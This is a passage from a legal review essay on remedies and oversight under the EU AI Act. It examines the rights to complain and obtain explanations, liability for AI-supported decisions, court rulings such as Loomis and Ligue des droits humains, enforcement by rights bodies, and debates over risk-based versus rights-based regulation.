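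The legislature justifies the thinner right in Recital 170 by stating that EU and national law "already provide effective remedies" to people harmed by AI. The traveller does have a right to go to court, but that remedy is effective only if the traveller can find out enough to bring a case. De Gregorio and Demkova (2024), in *The Constitutional Right to an Effective Remedy in the Digital Age*, argue that the EU's digital laws have multiplied procedures and left people unsure where to turn. They point out that states may require people to complain to an authority before going to court, as the Court accepted in *Puškár*, so a weak complaints procedure can delay a real remedy.

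There is little evidence yet on how complaints under the Act work, since the right to complain is only four months old and most of the duties it could enforce have not begun. Preparations are uneven. In *Ensuring rights in the age of AI*, a policy paper for two Italian campaign groups, Sacchetto and Carrer call the complaints provisions in Italy's draft AI law "embryonic and vague". They propose a standard form, an investigation stage and a right to appeal against the authority's decision. Austria's Ministry of Social Affairs has commissioned a manual on Article 86 for consumers (2025), and its companion manual (2025) covers how businesses should respond to requests.

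Compensation is even harder to get. For EU bodies, Article 41(3) requires a "sufficiently serious" breach, one in which the authority "manifestly and gravely disregarded the limits on its discretion". The Court applies essentially the same test to member states that breach EU law. Fink and Gentile worry that an authority's reliance on an AI recommendation could make its error look excusable, because the Court has sometimes treated reasonable reliance on another authority's view as relevant. People harmed by AI-supported decisions would then rarely win damages.

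The cases they cite, *British Telecommunications* and *Robins*, offer only limited support for such an excuse. In both, Britain had implemented a directive wrongly, and the Court considered that the Commission had raised no objection or had seemed to approve. A software supplier has no comparable public role. The Act's rules on human oversight should make blind reliance harder to defend, since overseers must be able to override a system and be aware of the tendency to trust it too much. But an authority that had followed all the Act's procedures could present this as evidence of care.

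Fink and Gentile placed some hope in the AI Liability Directive, which the Commission proposed in September 2022. It would have helped victims obtain evidence and let courts presume a causal link in some cases. The directive would not have directly changed the liability of EU bodies, but Fink and Gentile thought it might influence the principles behind that liability. The Commission announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw the proposal because it foresaw no agreement, and did so later that year.

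Sacchetto and Carrer look instead to the revised Product Liability Directive, which covers software and applies to products marketed after 9 December 2026. The directive would be of little use to the traveller because it makes manufacturers pay for death, injury, damaged property and lost data, but not for a cancelled trip or a lost job offer. A GDPR claim against the authority may be more promising, because the Court held in *Österreichische Post* (2023) that non-material damage need not reach any threshold of seriousness to be compensated. The traveller would still have to prove a breach of data protection law and actual harm from it.

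### Do individual rights come too late?

Even if the traveller wins, the system may go on flagging other people for the same bad reason, and most of them will not sue. Sanchez-Graells argues that this is a basic weakness of Articles 41 and 47, which protect individuals once an authority is dealing with their case. With AI, the important choice often comes earlier, when the authority selects a system and sets it up. Nobody can challenge that choice in the abstract. A faulty system can harm thousands of people before the first judgment, and the courts could not cope if they all sued.

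Sanchez-Graells proposes that an independent body license AI before public authorities use it, and that people have a right not to face decisions from unlicensed systems. Article 27 of the Act also requires a prior assessment, but the deployer does it, and Sanchez-Graells rejects self-assessment by the authority or its supplier. An authority that learned of possible harm would have to stop using the system and put things right for everyone affected, without waiting for claims. It would also report the problem to the licensing body so that similar systems elsewhere could be re-examined. Article 41 is flexibly worded, but its logic is individual, so Sanchez-Graells doubts that courts could derive all this from it and thinks legislation is probably necessary.

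The argument about scale is convincing, and nothing in Articles 85 or 86 resolves the problem. But licensing has limits too. A system can pass inspection and then fail because its data have changed or because officers trust it too much, and a licensing body with too few experts might approve whatever suppliers submit. The duty to repair the harm for everyone seems the stronger half of the proposal, since it would apply however the fault arose. But someone has to notice the fault first, and often that will be a person who asked for reasons and received an answer that made no sense.

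## Can risk regulation protect Charter rights, or must courts do it?

Gentile sees a role for both risk regulation and courts. The second half of the handbook chapter treats courts as regulators of AI, because judges shape how others may use it when they decide disputes about it. Gentile prefers judges who take the dangers of algorithms seriously, and concludes that "a risk-based approach by the judiciary" gives people effective guarantees and should guide lawmakers around the world. But Gentile thinks legislation can protect people more broadly, because it binds everyone rather than settling a single dispute. The 2022 and 2023 essays criticise the 2021 proposal sharply, but the chapter does not reject risk regulation.

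"Risk-based" means something different in court, however. The AI Act sorts systems by their use before anyone has been harmed, and its main duties don't apply to a system outside the listed uses, whatever that system does to a particular person. A court starts with that person and asks how far the algorithm shaped the decision and what could have gone wrong. Gentile does not draw this distinction, but it helps explain how she can praise a risk-based approach in judges and still, with Fink, find the 2021 proposal inadequate.

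### Why judges regulate AI

Gentile places this role of courts within digital constitutionalism, the subject of the handbook. Much of the writing on it concerns private companies. In *Google Spain* (2014), for example, the Court of Justice required a search engine to remove certain links about a person on request, which gave a company duties to protect fundamental rights. Constitutional law traditionally runs "vertically", from the state to the citizen. Gentile calls the newer pattern "diagonal" because it includes companies with power comparable to the state's. Her chapter focuses on the state, which scholars of digital constitutionalism have studied less.

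Judges took on this work because disputes about algorithms arose before there was legislation specific to them. They relied mainly on data protection law, administrative law and constitutional rights. Gentile divides the resulting decisions into two groups. In the first, courts treat the algorithm as another human tool and apply the ordinary rules without extra scrutiny, so the person affected may have to prove a fault in a system they cannot inspect. In the second, courts accept that automation creates distinct dangers and allow its use only with legal safeguards.

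### Four judgments

Gentile cites *Loomis*, a 2016 judgment of the Wisconsin Supreme Court, as an example of a court understating the risks. Police had found Loomis driving a car used in a shooting, and he pleaded guilty to eluding an officer. The sentencing judge considered his criminal record and his score from COMPAS, a commercial program that uses a questionnaire to estimate how likely a person is to reoffend. Loomis argued that this breached due process because COMPAS scored men higher than women and its developer kept the method secret.

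The court disagreed. It accepted sex as a factor and found that the judge would have passed the same sentence without the score. But it ordered that reports containing COMPAS scores carry warnings, including one that the developer had refused to disclose how the program weighs each factor. Gentile objects that the court acknowledged serious flaws, including evidence that COMPAS wrongly rated black defendants as high-risk far more often than white ones, and still did not apply strict scrutiny. She also regrets that it provided no safeguards against opacity. That is slightly harsh, since the warnings were a partial safeguard, though they help a cautious judge more than a defendant, who still cannot check the score.

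In June 2018, the French Constitutional Council considered a law that adapted French rules to the GDPR and allowed public authorities to take some decisions by algorithm alone. Opponents argued that this was unconstitutional, but the Council upheld the law because of the conditions attached to it. The authority had to define the criteria in advance and disclose in its decision that it had used an algorithm. It also had to control the algorithm, and any changes to it, well enough to explain to the person in detail how the algorithm had handled their data. An authority therefore could not base a decision solely on a system that rewrote its own rules without its control. The courts could review the decision afterwards.

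Neither the French nor the Wisconsin judges found a breach of rights. According to Gentile, the French judges allowed full automation only because the law contained guarantees, whereas the Wisconsin judges gave sentencing courts a list of points to consider.

In the Italian case, the country's highest administrative court, the Council of State, ruled against the authority in 2019. An algorithm had assigned the winners of a public competition for teachers to schools nationwide. Some teachers with high scores got posts far from home, while others with lower scores got posts nearby. The court saw advantages in digital administration, such as speed, but held that an administrative algorithm must be comprehensible and open to full review by a judge. This one failed because the authority could not show how it had allocated the posts, and because the outcome was illogical. Gentile approves of the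 judges examining the result itself rather than assuming, as in *Loomis*, that humans would have reached it anyway.

The AI Act might not help those teachers. Smuha and Yeung, in *The European Union's AI Act*, point out that the Act's definition of AI requires a system to make inferences, which seems to exclude traditional software that follows fixed rules. But the Italian court's requirements apply to any algorithm an authority uses to make decisions, however simple.

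The last case, *Ligue des droits humains* (2022), began when a Belgian human rights organisation challenged Belgium's law on passenger name records, the data that airlines hold about travellers. Under an EU directive, the authorities compare these data with databases and pre-set criteria to find possible terrorists and serious criminals. The Court of Justice upheld the directive but read it narrowly. Because the criteria had to be set in advance, the authorities could not use self-learning systems that changed them without human intervention. Gentile focuses on the Court's further point that the opacity of such technology may deprive people of the effective remedy that Article 47 guarantees. This is the closest precedent for the traveller whom software labels a "security risk". It suggests that a flag nobody can explain is a problem under Article 47 as well as under the duty to give reasons.

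### Is the stricter approach becoming dominant?

Gentile writes that the stricter approach seems to be "becoming dominant in the global jurisprudence of AI", but four cases cannot show that. Gentile presents them as selected illustrations and does not explain why these were chosen. The three strict judgments all come from Europe, where EU law already regulated automated decisions, and the fourth is from a US state. The chapter mentions courts in China, Brazil and Colombia as users of AI but discusses none of their rulings on it.

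The outcomes are also more mixed than the division into two groups suggests. Only the Italian court ruled against the authority. The French Council upheld a law that permitted full automation, and the EU Court left a mass screening scheme in place with tighter limits.

The difference may also have less to do with the judges' attitudes than with the law they were applying. The French and EU courts were reviewing legislation that already contained safeguards, which they could enforce or interpret strictly. In *Loomis*, the Wisconsin court was applying a general guarantee of due process to a sentencing tool. If that explains the contrast, *Loomis* partly supports the case for legislation. The Italian judgment is the best evidence for Gentile's view of courts, because the judges derived demanding requirements from general principles of administrative law.

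Elsewhere in the chapter, Gentile makes the narrower claim that European judges have been more cautious about automated decisions. The cases do support this claim, as do the two later data protection rulings on credit scoring, *SCHUFA* and *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*.

Gentile accepts that judges who fill gaps in the law will be accused of making it. She still thinks courts may prove best placed to respond to AI, because they are impartial, independent of political power and responsible for protecting rights. This is hard to reconcile with the concern in the 2022 essay that governments could influence courts through the software they supply. A court that relies on a ministry's software is less clearly independent when it judges another of that ministry's systems.

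Gentile's newer work appears to pursue the question of which institution controls the technology. Essex Law School lists an article with Oreste Pollicino on digitisation and the separation of powers, due in 2027 and subtitled "Regulation, Infrastructure, and Ecosystem". It also lists two 2026 papers on digital regulation and the "EU social contract", the theme of an EU-funded project that Gentile co-leads. Another listed item is evidence that Gentile and three Essex colleagues submitted to a British parliamentary inquiry into human rights and the regulation of AI. None of these titles mentions the AI Act.

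### Who would enforce the rules?

Legislation can protect more people than a judgment, but only if someone enforces it. Gentile came to this problem through the GDPR. As its title indicates, *Deficient by design?*, Gentile's 2022 article with Lynskey, is about whether weak cross-border enforcement results from the system's design. Under the GDPR, the data protection authority in the country of a company's main EU establishment normally leads a cross-border case. If an Austrian complains about a company based in Ireland, the Irish authority usually leads the investigation, and the Austrian authority can comment and object. The complainant's protection therefore depends on the resources, procedures and priorities of a regulator in another country.

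Gentile's three pieces on the AI Act do not apply the 2022 study to it, so any lesson from the study for the Act is an inference. For high-risk systems, the Act departs from the GDPR's arrangement. Each country's market surveillance authority can act against a system on its own market, so an Austrian regulator need not wait for an Irish one. Other states and the Commission can then object. But two regulators may treat the same product differently, and Pavlidis (2026), in *The EU AI Act and the Rights-Based Approach to Technological Governance*, warns that regulators' unequal capacities could make the protection of rights uneven.

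For the public uses of AI that concern Gentile most, the greater difficulty may be that national regulators have to supervise their own governments. The Act requires an especially independent regulator for AI systems used in policing, migration and the courts, but not for those used in welfare.

Under Article 77, as adopted in 2024, equality bodies, data protection authorities and other rights bodies can obtain the documentation the Act requires for Annex III systems when they need it for their work. If the documents do not show whether someone has breached laws that protect fundamental rights, these bodies can ask the market surveillance authority to organise a technical test. An equality body that suspected a welfare system of flagging too many foreign-born claimants could read the provider's bias tests and, if they were inconclusive, ask for new ones, but the Act gives individual claimants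 no such powers.

By May 2025, six months after the deadline for naming these bodies, 25 of the 27 member states had named a total of 210 authorities, according to Homo Digitalis (2025), a Greek digital rights group, which questioned whether this impressive number reflected reality. Kroet (2025) reported in *Italy and Hungary fail to appoint fundamental rights bodies under AI Act* that the two missing states were Italy and Hungary. Paolucci, who asks in a subtitle whether these authorities are "neglected priorities", notes that the deadline attracted less comment than others in the Act and that some states disclosed only part of their lists. In January 2026, Hermes Center (2026), an Italian digital rights group, was still recommending candidates, including the data protection authority, the authority for the rights of detainees and the commission that oversees strikes in essential public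 services.

Naming a body is easy, but it also needs people who can read a technical file. The duties that would produce most of those files have yet to begin. The EU Agency for Fundamental Rights similarly argues in Questione Giustizia (2026), an Italian law journal, that self-assessment works properly only alongside independent outside oversight by bodies with enough money and expertise in fundamental rights.

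Gauci, who runs a Maltese law firm, points to a more basic limit in *The European Union's AI Settlement*, which is that Article 77 allows rights bodies to gather information and request tests but not to halt a system. That is correct, although market surveillance authorities can order the withdrawal of a system that endangers fundamental rights, and they must cooperate with the rights bodies when they find such a risk. An equality body that wants a system halted therefore has to persuade a market surveillance authority to do it.

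### Can product rules protect rights at all?

Smuha and Yeung know the Act's origins well, since Yeung sat on the expert group that advised the Commission on AI ethics and Smuha coordinated it. They call the Act "meta-regulation", meaning that the law requires companies to run their own control systems, which officials mostly check later. A provider must identify the risks its product poses to fundamental rights, reduce them and judge whether the remaining risk is "acceptable". Smuha and Yeung doubt that a company should make this judgement, because the people who would suffer the harm might judge very differently.

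Their second objection concerns technical standards. A provider that follows an official standard is presumed to comply with the Act, and anyone who disagrees must prove otherwise. The standards will therefore largely determine how much protection people get. But engineers and computer scientists dominate the committees that write them, and companies can afford to take part far more easily than campaign groups.

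Even a well-balanced committee would find rights hard to measure. An engineer can test how much of a chemical leaks from a toy, but whether a border system interferes with privacy more than is justified depends on whom it affects, its purpose and the alternatives. The Fundamental Rights Agency has since joined the European committee that develops the AI standards, which may help with the shortage of expertise but not much with measurement.

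Smuha and Yeung argue that self-certification fails, citing a study by Larson and Jordan. It found that toy recalls over two years were 9 to 20 times more frequent in the EU, where makers assess many toys themselves, than in the United States, which requires outside testing. More active inspectors might also explain the difference, so the figures do not isolate the effect of self-assessment. Smuha and Yeung also cite the French company PIP, which filled breast implants with industrial silicone. An outside certifier had approved the implants after auditing the company's quality system, without having to inspect the implants themselves. Although PIP committed fraud, the case counts against the idea that outside certifiers would be enough to fix the Act, because a certifier who reads a provider's documents may learn little about how an AI system treats people.

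Smuha and Yeung expect the Charter, the GDPR and the European Convention on Human Rights to matter even more as authorities and companies hand tasks to AI. Fink and Gentile had reached a similar view of the 2021 proposal, finding that the right to good administration protected people better than the proposal did. But Gentile mostly objects to the lack of things a legislature could add to a risk-based law, such as individual rights and independent supervisors, whereas Smuha and Yeung doubt the product-safety model itself. Gentile does not say in her writings on the Act whether a provider could ever properly assess a risk to fundamental rights, although there is a related doubt in the Estonian workshop report about using standards to secure judicial independence.

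In *The Pitfalls of the European Union's Risk-Based Approach to Digital Rulemaking*, Leufer and Hidvegi argue that the AI Act weakens protection by departing from the approach of the GDPR, which they regard as rights-based. Gauci gives an example of the difference. Under the GDPR, an organisation must consult the regulator before going ahead if its own assessment shows that a high risk remains. Under Article 27 of the AI Act, an authority sends the regulator its rights assessment but does not have to wait for a reply.

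Mei and Sag (2025), in *The Illusion of Rights-Based AI Regulation*, think that even the GDPR is not really rights-based. In their view, the EU uses the language of rights as "rhetorical cover" for managing risk and keeping a divided continent stable. They trace this preference to the Peace of Westphalia in 1648 and compare EU and American law in five fields. Their most striking example is misinformation. American free-speech law blocks most restrictions on false statements, whereas the EU requires online platforms to limit their spread, so here American law gives more weight to an individual right. Mei and Sag dispute the assumption that countries which value rights ought to copy the EU, but they do not claim that the American model is better overall.

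The long history is weak evidence about the AI Act. A fear that one state might dominate its neighbours does not explain why the Act regulates welfare scoring or software that assesses asylum claims. The law's effect also matters more to the person affected than its motive. A logging duty that the EU adopted for stability could still produce the record a traveller needs to win a case.

Gentile disagrees with Mei and Sag about exporting a model, though she does not discuss the EU's motives. She wants the cautious judicial approach to guide regulation across the world, while they want each country to develop rules that suit its own history. Her comparison of America and Europe also reaches the opposite conclusion from their comparison on misinformation, since the American court protects the individual least in her four cases. Both comparisons can be right, because theirs is about free speech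 and hers is about due process.

Pavlidis makes the case for the Act, arguing that fundamental rights operate within it as "legal thresholds and procedural triggers". Whether a listed system counts as high-risk depends partly on whether it poses a significant risk to rights. Providers must check their training data for biases that could harm rights. A regulator can order a recall because of a risk to rights. Authorities supervising a company's test of a new system must stop the test if they find a significant risk to rights that nobody can effectively reduce.

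Pavlidis is right that these provisions impose legal duties, which answers the criticism that rights are only symbolic. But most of the provisions determine when a procedure starts, and the provider is often the first to decide whether the threshold for starting it has been reached. Pavlidis also concedes that only some deployers must assess the impact on rights, that the right to an explanation is conditional, and that people will struggle to challenge decisions because they lack information and the law is complex.

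Gentile's reading of the French judgment comes closest to Pavlidis's position. In that case, the legislature wrote the safeguards and the judges treated them as conditions for lawful full automation, so an authority that ignored one risked losing in court. Many duties in the AI Act, such as logging and human oversight, could work the same way, but the Act has no rule invalidating an official decision when the provider or the authority breaches them. National courts will have to decide the effect of such a breach under their own administrative law and the Charter.
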